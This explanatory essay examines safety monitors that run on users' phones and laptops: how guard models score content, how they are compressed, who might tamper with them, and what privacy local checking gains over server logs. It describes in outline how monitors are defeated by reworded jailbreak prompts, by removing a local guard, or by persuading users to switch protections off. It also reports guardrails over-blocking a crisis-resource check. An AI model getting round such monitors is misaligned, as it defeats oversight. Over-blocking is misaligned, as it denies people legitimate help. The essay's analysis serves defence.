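# Safety monitors that run on the user's own device: tampering, logging and trust

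## What a safety monitor on the device does and what it replaces

A safety monitor for an AI system is software that checks what a person writes, what the system writes back or what the system is about to do, and warns or blocks when something breaks a rule. Most monitors run on the servers of the company that offers the system. Since about 2024, developers have also put them on phones and laptops, so that the user's messages and pictures can be checked without leaving the device. This is good for privacy, but it also puts the monitor on a machine that the user may control.

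A local monitor has two parts, both running on the user's own device. The first is a guard model, which only classifies content as allowed or not allowed under a written policy and outputs the result as a word or a number. The second is software that acts on that result by withholding the reply, hiding the picture or showing a warning.

### From text to verdict

Meta introduced the usual design in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which took a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size) and trained it further to classify conversations. The model receives a conversation and a list of risk categories, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. Developers can replace the list because it is part of the input. This design still prevails, according to *A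 Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), and current versions have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Models of that size need a graphics processor to respond quickly, because a verdict takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

Shieldstral, a guard of 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, makes the steps easy to follow, and litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a conversion of it for phones, documents them in detail. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to hurt a person without getting caught. Before the chatbot receives the question, the monitor's software packs it into a form with three fields: an instruction about context and strictness, a single yes-or-no question (whether the content promotes physical violence, say) and the text under judgment. The guard model processes the form once and produces a raw number for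 each word that it might output next. Only two of those numbers matter, the one for "yes" and the one for "no". Call them z_yes and z_no. A standard formula turns the gap between them into a score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no))

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If the "yes" number is 2 higher, the score is about 0.88. The software treats the content as a violation if the score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default in Shieldstral.

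The choice of that threshold determines which mistakes the monitor makes. litert-community tested the converted guard on 200 texts, half of them unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, with a broad question about whether the content was unsafe, the guard caught about 96 of the 100 unsafe texts (a recall of about 0.96). It also flagged about 27 of the 100 harmless ones, so about 78% of the texts it flagged were unsafe (a precision of about 0.78). A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless texts but miss more unsafe ones. The wording of the question also shifts this balance, and the score varies somewhat with the kind of processor that runs the model, so the conversion's documentation tells developers to tune both the question and the threshold on their own data. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 is useful for ranking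 models, but it doesn't show how a threshold trades missed unsafe texts against false alarms.

Depending on the score, the acting software can pass the prompt to the main model, block it, or show a warning and let the person decide. If the prompt passes, the main model writes a reply, and many monitors then check the prompt and reply together, because an innocent-looking prompt can draw a harmful answer. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) treat admitting a request and releasing a response as separate decisions, and argue that neither can replace the other. They also found that the checks depend on each other. In their system, which answers questions from a store of documents, the final check was right 96.0% of the time when it had the evidence gathered at earlier stages, and 69.5% of the time without it.

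The monitor does all of this outside the main model, whereas refusal training teaches the main model itself to decline unsafe requests. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that compressing a small model to fit a device can weaken those refusals. A developer who wants to add a rule to the main model has to train it again. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *MobileGrail* that a developer with a separate guard only has to update the guard.

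### Making the monitor small enough

The first Llama Guard was far too large for a phone, but a year later Meta had a version that fitted. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) reduced a language model's size on the device from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes in four steps.

They first pruned the network, which means deleting parts that contribute little. They kept 12 of its 16 layers, dropping those that least changed the signal passing through them, and narrowed the layers that remained. They then quantized the model, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. Next, they reduced the number of words and word fragments ("tokens") the model can choose from. A general language model chooses among 128,000 tokens, but this guard needs only 20, enough for "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and some punctuation. Keeping only those 20 cut the output layer from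 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000. Finally, they used distillation, training the small model to imitate the outputs of a guard with 8 billion parameters, which recovered 1.3 points of F1.

On a Motorola phone's ordinary processor, the resulting model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and generated at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so most of the delay is the wait for the first token.

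On Meta's internal English test, the small guard reached an F1 of 0.904 and wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless texts, compared with 0.939 and 4.0% for the version with 8 billion parameters. That loss came from the step down to a 1-billion-parameter model, and compressing that model caused no further loss. In other languages, the effect of compression was mixed. F1 held level or rose in Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese, but fell from 0.939 to 0.873 in French. In German, the small guard wrongly flagged 13.5% of harmless texts, compared with 3.2% for the large one. Fedorov and colleagues advise developers to use the larger guard where they can, and warn that categories such as defamation and elections require current facts that such a guard may lack.

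Tests run outside Meta give lower figures than these. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen guards, and the large Llama Guard 3, the better of the two, scored an F1 of 0.76 on prompts from the public test set Aegis-2.0. On another set it missed 43% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. Some of the drop may come from differences in how developers define harmful content. Even so, the gap between the large guard's scores on Meta's test (0.939) and on Aegis-2.0 (0.76) is several times the gap between Meta's large and small guards.

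*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Texas A&M University, describes a guard for compressed language models that people download and run on their phones. Some of these models answered plainly harmful questions without any trickery. The guard checks only prompts, and passes on those it classifies as answerable. Its classifier is ELECTRA, a compact text model with 15 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the server guards the researchers compared it with. They trained it on 2,440 prompts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o across 61 categories of harm. Half were prompts a model should answer, and half were prompts it should not.

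The classifier was right 97.75% of the time on that data. Nakka and colleagues then placed it in front of seven small language models on a phone and sent them 170 harmful instructions, some worded plainly and some reworded with two published jailbreak methods (techniques for getting a request past a model's safeguards). On average across models and methods, the classifier removed at least 87% of the unsafe responses the models had given without it. Its filtering accuracy was 94%, second to Google's ShieldGemma among the guards compared, and a check took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones.

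The 94% alone doesn't show whether LiteLMGuard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because both test sets contain only harmful instructions. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100%. The only evidence on false alarms is a 2.9% rate on prompts that GPT-4o wrote for the same dataset, which may not resemble what people type into their phones. LiteLMGuard also never examines the reply, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a prompt it has let through.

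Results from several guards published in 2026 suggest that small models can judge single prompts almost as well as larger ones. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) has 0.3 billion parameters and averages an F1 of 87.7 (out of 100) on tests of harmful prompts, 1.7 points behind the best guard in the comparison, which has 7 billion. ShieldGemma's largest version, with 27 billion, did substantially worse than several of the smaller guards. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), classifiers with 86 million and 304 million parameters came close to a guard built on a model with 8 billion. Some developers now offer a choice of sizes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) comes in a version with 0.8 billion parameters, for a quick first check on every request, and a larger one with 4 billion.

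Compression also now loses little accuracy. The 4-bit Shieldstral takes up 2.2 gibibytes, and its F1 on the 200 test texts stayed within about a point of the original's. Its verdict differed on four or five of the texts, all of which the original had scored close to the threshold. An iPhone 17 Pro took between 1.8 and 2.8 seconds to check a short text. Images take 10 seconds or more.

Judging actions is harder than judging text, and small guards still do much worse at it than cloud models. MobileGrail monitors an AI agent that operates a phone on the user's behalf, and it checks each tap before the tap takes effect. A payment to the right person and a payment to the wrong one can look the same on the screen, so the guard has to keep a record of what the user authorised many steps earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 210 task runs that ended in a violation, each matched with a harmless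 run in which the user had permitted the same operations. Their 2-billion-parameter guard stopped 76.2% of the violations, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the cloud, stopped 95.5%. The small guard also interfered at least once in 15.7% of the harmless runs, compared with 7.6% for Gemini.

Compression to 4 bits again explains little of the gap, accounting for at most 1.4 percentage points. On a phone processor, the guard took a median of 4.7 seconds per check, which is a long wait before every tap but slightly faster than the round trip to Gemini. The timed version had skipped the last stage of training and stopped 71.4% of violations. In a live trial of 110 tasks, the guard cut fully successful attacks on the agent from 13 to 3. The agent also finished more tasks (58, up from 48), because each block comes with an explanation that lets it continue another way.

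### Two systems in use

Apple and Google have both put monitors of this kind on phones that people already own.

Apple runs separate guardrail models alongside the language model that ships with its operating systems, to intercept harmful prompts (Apple, 2025). That language model has about 3 billion parameters, and any app developer can use it (Apple, 2025). In June 2026 Apple announced a new generation with two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple's safety work still includes language-specific guardrail models as well as the training of the main models.

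Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that guardrails check both the model's input and its output. The input includes the app's standing instructions, the user's prompt and any calls to outside tools. Because the output is also checked, a prompt written to get past the input check may still be stopped. When the guardrails block something, the app receives an error and its developer decides what the user sees. A feature that works unprompted in the background can show nothing, but someone waiting for an answer should get an explanation or another option. The speakers compare the layers of protection to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Apple supplies the guardrails, and the developer is responsible for the other layers: careful instructions, control over how user text enters the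 prompt, and checks suited to the app.

Neither of Apple's two overviews gives an error rate for the guardrails, but developers have complained on Apple's forum about false alarms. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, one describes trying to get a harmless, factual sporting name past the guardrail on iOS 27. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes a more serious case. An app that interrupts people's social media use asks the language model whether the user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can show crisis resources. The guardrails often block this exchange, and then the resources don't appear. Two forum posts aren't enough to establish how common false alarms are, but the second shows that blocking is not always the cautious choice.

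Android's counterpart is SafetyCore, a system service for phones with Android 9 or later. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* describes it as shared infrastructure that apps can use to protect people from unwanted content. It classifies content only when an app requests it. The classification runs on the phone, and neither the content nor the result goes to Google. Its best-known use is the Sensitive Content Warnings feature in Google Messages.

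Apple's guardrails run whenever an app calls Apple's model, whether or not the app's developer thought about safety. SafetyCore runs only when an app requests it.

### What the company's server provides

Both systems run checks on the phone that companies have ordinarily run on their own servers. When someone uses a chatbot over the internet, the text goes to the company's server, where a guard model checks the prompt, the main model writes a reply, and the guard checks the reply before the server returns anything. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a typical filter, which is on by default whenever a customer runs one of the language models. It splits input and output into sentences and scores each for how likely it is to be inappropriate.

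The drawback of this arrangement is that the company receives everything. Zhang and colleagues note that for a guard that watches a phone's screen, this includes payments, private messages and medical records. In return, the operator gets five guarantees, which come almost entirely from the user having no access to the machine the guard model runs on, rather than from the model's quality.

Coverage is the guarantee that everything the monitor is meant to check passes through it. On a server, every request must go through the monitor to reach the main model, so requests from a phone app and a web browser get the same check. Coverage is different from accuracy, and a monitor that misses 43% of harmful requests can still have perfect coverage if it examines every request.

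Integrity means that the monitor runs as its maker built it. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, a customer who finds the filter annoying cannot raise it to 0.99. The company's own staff can still change it, so the guarantee holds only against people outside the company.

Running the monitor on a server also keeps its weights (its parameters) and rules secret from outsiders. Someone whose prompt the server rejects learns that it failed, but not its score or how close it came to passing. Some operators have only part of this secrecy. Meta published the weights of Llama Guard, so a company that runs it unaltered can keep only its threshold and the wording of its policy secret.

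A fourth guarantee, record, is that someone can later examine a trustworthy account of what the monitor checked and decided. If a parent complains that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice, the company can look up whether the monitor checked that reply and what it decided. For each decision, the system built by Zhou and colleagues stores the check responsible, the policy applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome. They keep passes as well as blocks because they count letting something through as a decision too. A log of blocks alone would have no entry for the reply the parent complained about.

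The final guarantee is revision, which means that the maker can replace a faulty or outdated monitor everywhere. If a guard on a server starts rejecting the names of athletes, the operator corrects it once, and every user's next request goes through the corrected version. Often the fix involves no training. Zhou and colleagues keep their moderation rules and thresholds in a configuration file, separate from the language model, so they can change a rule by editing the file. Guard models need such updates because the prompts people send keep changing. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that their own guard is not trained continuously and may misjudge prompts unlike those it has seen.

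## Who might tamper with the monitor, and whom it protects

On a company's server, all five guarantees hold against everyone outside the company. A phone has no such clear boundary. Its user, its owner and the maker of its monitor may want different things, and strangers send it calls and pictures. Whether a local monitor is secure therefore depends on who is trying to defeat it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report on device scanning by a group including the security researchers Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, recommends starting any security design by working out who is likely to attack the system and why. The designer should also ask who has an incentive to protect it and who suffers when it fails.

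### The parties

Seven parties matter for a local monitor:

- The user, who holds the phone or types at the keyboard.
- The device owner, who has authority over what runs on it. This is usually the user, but it may be a parent or an employer.
- The app maker, who decides whether the app sends its content to the monitor.
- The monitor's maker, who builds the guard model and the software around it. On an iPhone this is Apple, which also makes the operating system.
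- The outside attacker, such as a scammer, who can reach the device only by sending something to it, planting harmful software on it or persuading its user to do something.
- A third person who may be harmed, such as the target of a threat that someone writes with a chatbot's help.
- The state, which may require a monitor by law, as in the British plan for nudity blocking on children's phones.

Security researchers usually study only some of these parties. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) examined the privacy of AI features built into operating systems. They list seven kinds of access an attacker might have, from planting instructions in a document to running malware, and they include people who share the device and administrators who manage it. They leave out the device's own user because they want to protect that user's privacy. They also assume that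 the operating system's maker does not try to steal data, since a maker who did could read every file and forge any evidence the user sees. Users of a local monitor have to make the same assumption.

Other researchers concentrate on protecting the model's maker. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on attacks against models that run on devices and on defences against those attacks. Half of the defences protect the maker's intellectual property, though only about a quarter of the attack papers concern its theft. About a third of the attack papers deal with adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make the model err, but the review found no defence papers for these. A person who relies on a scam detector needs the opposite priorities, because a message crafted to fool the detector could cost them their savings, while a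 stolen copy of it would do them little harm.

### Five cases

An adult who turns on Scam Detection, Google's monitor for phone calls, can turn it off again for one call or for all calls, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*. It is off by default. On recent Pixel phones, a language model on the device analyses the conversation and warns the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration if a scam seems likely. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes an IT professional who stayed on the line with a convincing caller who claimed to be from the bank, and hung up after the warning appeared. Google chose this story, so it illustrates the feature's purpose but is weak evidence of how often the feature works.

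A user has no motive to tamper with a monitor that protects them from phone scams, but a scammer can try to persuade them to disable it. Kleidermacher (2025) explains in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* that phone scammers often talk people into changing their security settings. Android therefore stops users from disabling Play Protect, its built-in scanner for harmful apps, while they are on a call with someone outside their contacts. Honest callers have an interest too, because Scam Detection analyses both sides of the conversation. It beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes afterwards to let the other participants know that it is on.

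An adult who has turned on blurring for unwanted images is in a similar position. In Google Messages, the feature is off by default for adults, but once it is on, the phone blurs pictures and videos that may contain nudity, and the user can open them anyway. Apple offers adults a comparable warning, which also covers gore and violence. The feature lets users decide whether to look at a picture that the sender may want them to see. Opening a blurred picture therefore doesn't count as tampering. Google acknowledges that its classifier sometimes misses nudity or flags harmless pictures. A user who gets tired of the false alarms can turn the feature off, which removes only their own protection.

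The same Google feature works differently on a child's phone. Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users* covers children whose accounts are managed by a parent. These children cannot turn the warnings off or uninstall SafetyCore, the system service that classifies the images. The parent controls the setting from another device, and the child gets a notification when the parent changes it. Unsupervised teenagers aged 13 to 17 also start with the warnings on, but can turn them off.

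Google and Apple both let parents control the setting. In Google's design, even a supervised child can open a blurred picture after reading the warning. Apple is stricter with children under 13. If the parent has set a passcode for Screen Time, Apple's parental controls, the parent has to enter it before the child can view the picture.

The parent wants this monitor to run, and often the child does not object. BMG Research surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the British government (*Children's circumvention behaviours online*, 2026). Of those who had recently seen explicit sexual content online, 40% had come across it while scrolling and 25% had been searching for it. A child who never wanted to see a picture has no more reason to disable the blurring than an adult in the same position.

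Other children do have a reason. In the same survey, 39% had got around an age check at least once. Most of these children had met simple website checks, such as a request for a date of birth, so the figure is better evidence of motive than of ability to defeat a monitor on a phone. MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026) describes a more relevant survey, in which the UK's privacy regulator questioned more than 4,000 children and their parents. It reports that 41% of the children had tried to bypass parental monitoring tools. Research Live's *ICO finds growing gap between parental confidence and reality of children online* adds that 91% of parents said they used such controls, and nearly half of the children said avoiding them was easy. These figures cover parental tools in general, so they don't give a failure rate for a monitor built into the operating system.

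A parent may also be the person a child needs protection from. *Bugs in our Pockets* points out that most threats to children come from people they know, including family members. A monitor that reported a child's private messages to a controlling parent could put that child in more danger. Apple's version lets the child choose a trusted adult to message for help, though it prompts children under 13 to contact a parent or guardian.

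Suppose a company installs a monitor on its staff's laptops to stop people from pasting client records into a chatbot. The employer owns the laptops and wants the monitor to run. The clients, who are third parties, also benefit from it. An employee may welcome a warning that prevents an embarrassing mistake, but may also resent a false alarm before a deadline or object to the employer checking what they write.

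An employer protects the employee but may also intrude on their privacy. Chung and Badhe treat administrators' access as something a privacy audit should examine. They note that being authorized to manage a device does not by itself mean being able to read its contents. They also distinguish controls that only administrators can see from controls that give the user a say. An employer who wants staff to leave the monitor alone has a practical reason to settle what administrators can read and what say users have, because an employee who knows that the monitor blocks client records without storing drafts has less reason to remove it.

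The last case is a person who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, on their own computer and wants its help to hurt someone. The model's maker, the state and the intended victim all want a monitor to run, but none of them controls the computer, and the victim may not know about the conversation. The user does not want a monitor and can delete or replace it like any other software.

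### What each adversary controls

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI models in phones, divides attackers by the part of the system they control. An input-level adversary chooses what goes into the model but leaves the model and its software unchanged. A model-level adversary copies or alters the model file on the device. An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the model while it runs, for example by reading its contents from memory. One person can be all three. The table applies these types to the five cases.

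| Case | Who may want to defeat the monitor | Control of the input | Access to the model file or running process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam warnings | The caller | Yes, over their own side of the call | Only through malware or by persuading the user |
| Blurred images | The sender | Yes, over the picture | Only through malware or by persuading the user |
| Child's phone | The child, or someone sending pictures | Each controls what they send | Limited for the child while the parent's restrictions hold |
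| Company laptop | The employee | Yes, over what they type | Limited while the employer's restrictions hold |
| Open-weight model at home | The user | Yes | Yes |

Huang and colleagues consider it a strong and less practical assumption that an attacker controls the model's input, because a phone's user normally decides what the model receives. That is reasonable for one of their examples, an app that checks the user's own photograph for skin cancer. But in scam detection an attacker ordinarily does control the input, because the monitor has to analyse what the scammer chooses to say.

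They rate model-level attacks as often more practical, since the maker ships the model to every device and an attacker can work on a copy they control. Execution-level attacks are also practical on the attacker's own device, but harder against someone else's phone while it is in use. By these judgments, a private computer is the worst case for a monitor, because the only device involved is the attacker's own. We may also learn little about one adversary from a test against another. Nakka and colleagues tested their phone guard by varying the wording of the prompts and left the guard in place, so their results apply to a user who rewords a request but not to one who removes the guard.

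### A user who changes their mind

Someone who turned on scam warnings might later try to turn them off, either because they interrupted too many honest calls or because a caller claiming to be from the bank said they were blocking an urgent refund. The phone registers the same tap in both cases. Turning the warnings off immediately would give the scammer what they wanted, but keeping them on would prevent users from declining help they had asked for.

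Google lets users turn off Scam Detection during a call, but not Play Protect. They can turn off Scam Detection from the call's menu, which respects their choice but leaves the switch within reach while a scammer is talking to them. Google explains in its review of 2025 that it disables the Play Protect switch during calls so that scammers can't trick people into using it. Users who still want to turn the scanner off can do so once the call ends.

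A user can also choose to give up some freedom to make exceptions later. Google (2025) describes Advanced Protection, a setting for journalists, elected officials and anyone else who wants stronger security. It turns on a group of protections that "cannot be disabled" individually. Google planned to integrate Scam Detection for calls with it.

Android will make users wait a day before they can install apps from developers whose identity Google has not verified (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Users first confirm that nobody is coaching them and restart the phone. After the wait, they confirm their choice with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The restart cuts off any call or remote connection a scammer is using, and the wait gives the user time to think or ask for help. Forsythe cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the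 past year.

This delay applies to installing apps, but the same reasoning would apply to a monitor's off switch. A day's wait is a minor inconvenience to a determined owner, but it removes the urgency that scammers depend on. It would probably do less against a romance scam, because the scammer may spend weeks winning the victim's trust before asking for money. Forsythe announced the measure before its launch, so the case for it rested on how scammers behave rather than on results from users.

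### Service and restraint

*Bugs in our Pockets* distinguishes software that protects the user, such as antivirus programs and ad blockers, from client-side scanning, which "acts against the user". Client-side scanning means checking content on someone's device for material that someone else wants found. A similar distinction applies to local monitors. A monitor serves its user when the user wants it to catch what it checks for, but restrains the user when its purpose is to stop or report something the user wants to do.

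Scam warnings and image blurring for adults are services, while a guard against harmful requests on a private computer restrains the person making them. On a child's phone, image blurring can be a service when a stranger sends a picture and a restraint when the child looks for one. A monitor on a company laptop can also be both. A monitor can switch between the two roles without any change to its software, for example when an adult who asked for warnings no longer wants them but can't turn them off.

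People with nothing illegal to hide may reasonably want to remove a monitor because they fear how others could use it. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that governments could order a scanning system to look for more than its original targets, that corrupt staff or hackers could misuse it, and that an abusive partner could turn it against the phone's owner.

The threats a monitor's maker has to defend against depend on whether the monitor serves its user or restrains them. Users will usually keep a monitor that serves them installed and accept its updates, so its maker can concentrate on malware, deceptive inputs and scammers who talk people into switching it off. A monitor that restrains its user has to withstand tampering by the person holding the device. This requires someone else to have authority over the device, as a parent has over a supervised phone or an employer over a company laptop.

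## What privacy is gained when checking stays on the device

A monitor is easier to protect from its users on a company's server than on their phones. Developers who put it on the phone anyway do so mainly for privacy. In *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, Zhang and Couque (2024) recommend Google's on-device model to app developers who want extra privacy, because the model processes prompts on the phone without contacting a server. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that running a model locally gives users direct control over the model and their data. They also note that rules in fields such as healthcare and finance often limit sending sensitive data to outside servers. A hospital under such rules may be able to use a monitor only if it runs locally.

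Local checking also works without an internet connection and avoids the delay of sending data to a server. The gain in speed can be small, though, as it was for MobileGrail's guard.

The privacy argument is that monitoring on the device is more private than monitoring on a server, because private content is safest if it never leaves the device and a local monitor can work without sending anything out. To test this argument, we need to know what could leave the device.

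### Four things that can leak

Suppose a stranger sends someone a nude picture and the recipient's phone blurs it. The picture is the content, and the phone's label of "nudity" is the verdict. The check itself is also information, because it reveals that a picture arrived at a certain time. If the phone blurs twenty pictures from the same number in a month, the checks form a pattern that suggests harassment.

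A safety monitor's verdicts can be sensitive even if nobody keeps the messages that triggered them. For example, a list showing that a chatbot's guard flagged someone for self-harm on three nights in a week reveals a great deal about that person. Companies sometimes deliberately share a verdict without the content. OpenAI may alert a parent when its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, but it doesn't let the parent read them.

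The table compares Android's SafetyCore with a typical server monitor.

| What can leak | SafetyCore, under Google's promise | Typical server monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Google does not receive it | The company receives it |
| Verdict | Google does not receive it, but the requesting app does | The company produces it and may store it |
| Fact of a check | Google receives no identifiable data, but the requesting app knows | The company knows the account and the time |
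| Patterns over time | Google receives no identifiable history, but the app could build one | The company can compare checks across months and accounts |

Google's promise about SafetyCore covers Google's own servers, but not what the requesting app does with a verdict. It rules out Google receiving content, results or identifiable data, but not statistics that identify nobody, such as a count of crashes. According to Google, two other Android services that process data on the phone, Android System Intelligence and Private Compute Services, collect crash logs, diagnostics and device identifiers, though it describes the collection of analytics data as optional. This doesn't show that SafetyCore does the same, but it does show that a service described as "on-device" can still send reports to its maker.

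With a server monitor, all four kinds of information reach the company, which may keep them for different lengths of time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers the consumer versions of its chatbot, Claude. When automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain for five years after the text is deleted.

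### What companies keep and who reads it

When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic and OpenAI normally erase it from their systems within 30 days. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user lets it train models on them. Some business customers have had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers.

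According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has by default kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days since 9 June 2026, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse, such as an espionage campaign, becomes visible only when a classifier can compare many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

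Some business customers objected to the new policy. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic responded by letting customers store the data in their own cloud accounts while its software still monitors it. Flagged items go to the customer's own reviewers instead of Anthropic's staff, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. This reduces what Anthropic's staff can see, though the monitor does not run on anyone's phone. The system suits customers with their own security teams, such as banks, better than people at home.

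OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff review the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it tells the police, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI gives governments data on request only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

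OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the company didn't report how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters, so the total is little help in judging how often the referrals were right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

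One referral concerned a 25-year-old man in Florida who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report. In May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers checked that the woman was safe and then arrested him. She had saved many threatening messages he had sent her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats, and received eight years' probation.

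A central log helped to protect someone in this case, but the police received only the man's side of the conversation. Rijo reports that a Brazilian farmer, arrested after another referral and accused of discussing plans to kill his young son, spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. One side of a conversation may not be enough to tell a plan from fiction.

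A company can also see a warning sign and not report it. In 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but decided the case did not meet its standard for telling the police. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, which cites CBS News for these facts, argues for a lower standard. A lower standard would also lead companies to report more people who pose no danger. Futurism warns that someone could impersonate another person and type threats to send the police to that person's home.

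### The ChatGPT logs in court

People may also want a company's log for reasons unrelated to safety. After The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, it and other plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT conversations from then on, including those users deleted, as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs* reports. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, along with most business use through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that duty ended on 26 September 2025. After that date, the company still stored a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the Times wanted it kept.

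The plaintiffs also asked OpenAI to hand over conversations, at first 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In July 2025 they asked the court for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and produce only the relevant chats, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, a random selection from December 2022 to November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case.

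On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders. He reasoned that Wang had weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, and that the limit of 20 million chats, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected that privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied. On 9 March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

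In July 2026, the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use, and that it redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were unusable. If the second allegation is true, removing private details also removed much of the evidence.

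The two sides disagree about how much these orders harmed users. In a letter to the court that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI compared the demand to letting people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. A Times spokesperson told Fox News, in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because OpenAI itself anonymises the chats and a court order protects them. The safeguards make it unlikely that a stranger will learn who wrote a particular chat, but the plaintiffs' lawyers and consultants can still read the chats of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

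OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege" to protect people's chats, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025) reports. Such a privilege would restrict who could demand the central log, but the log would still exist and could be stolen. OpenAI describes itself as a target of organised criminals and state intelligence services. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data in the first place.

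### Testing the premises

The preservation order is good evidence for the first premise, that content is safest if it never leaves the device. The order overrode OpenAI's practice of erasing deleted chats within 30 days. It didn't affect customers with zero data retention because, as OpenAI explains, there was nothing stored to preserve, and a company likewise can't hand over a message it never received.

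A message kept on the phone can still be exposed if the police seize the phone, malware infects it or a family member picks it up. Tsiatsikas and colleagues observe that local processing narrows an attacker's targets to the device, but that researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections that isolate models there.

With local monitoring, a seized phone exposes mainly one person's messages, while a stolen server log could expose millions of people's. The messages are also usually on the phone already, so checking them there creates no extra copy unless the monitor saves one. These advantages matter most against mass theft and broad court orders. They help less when someone's partner searches their phone, because a saved list of flagged messages would be easiest to find there.

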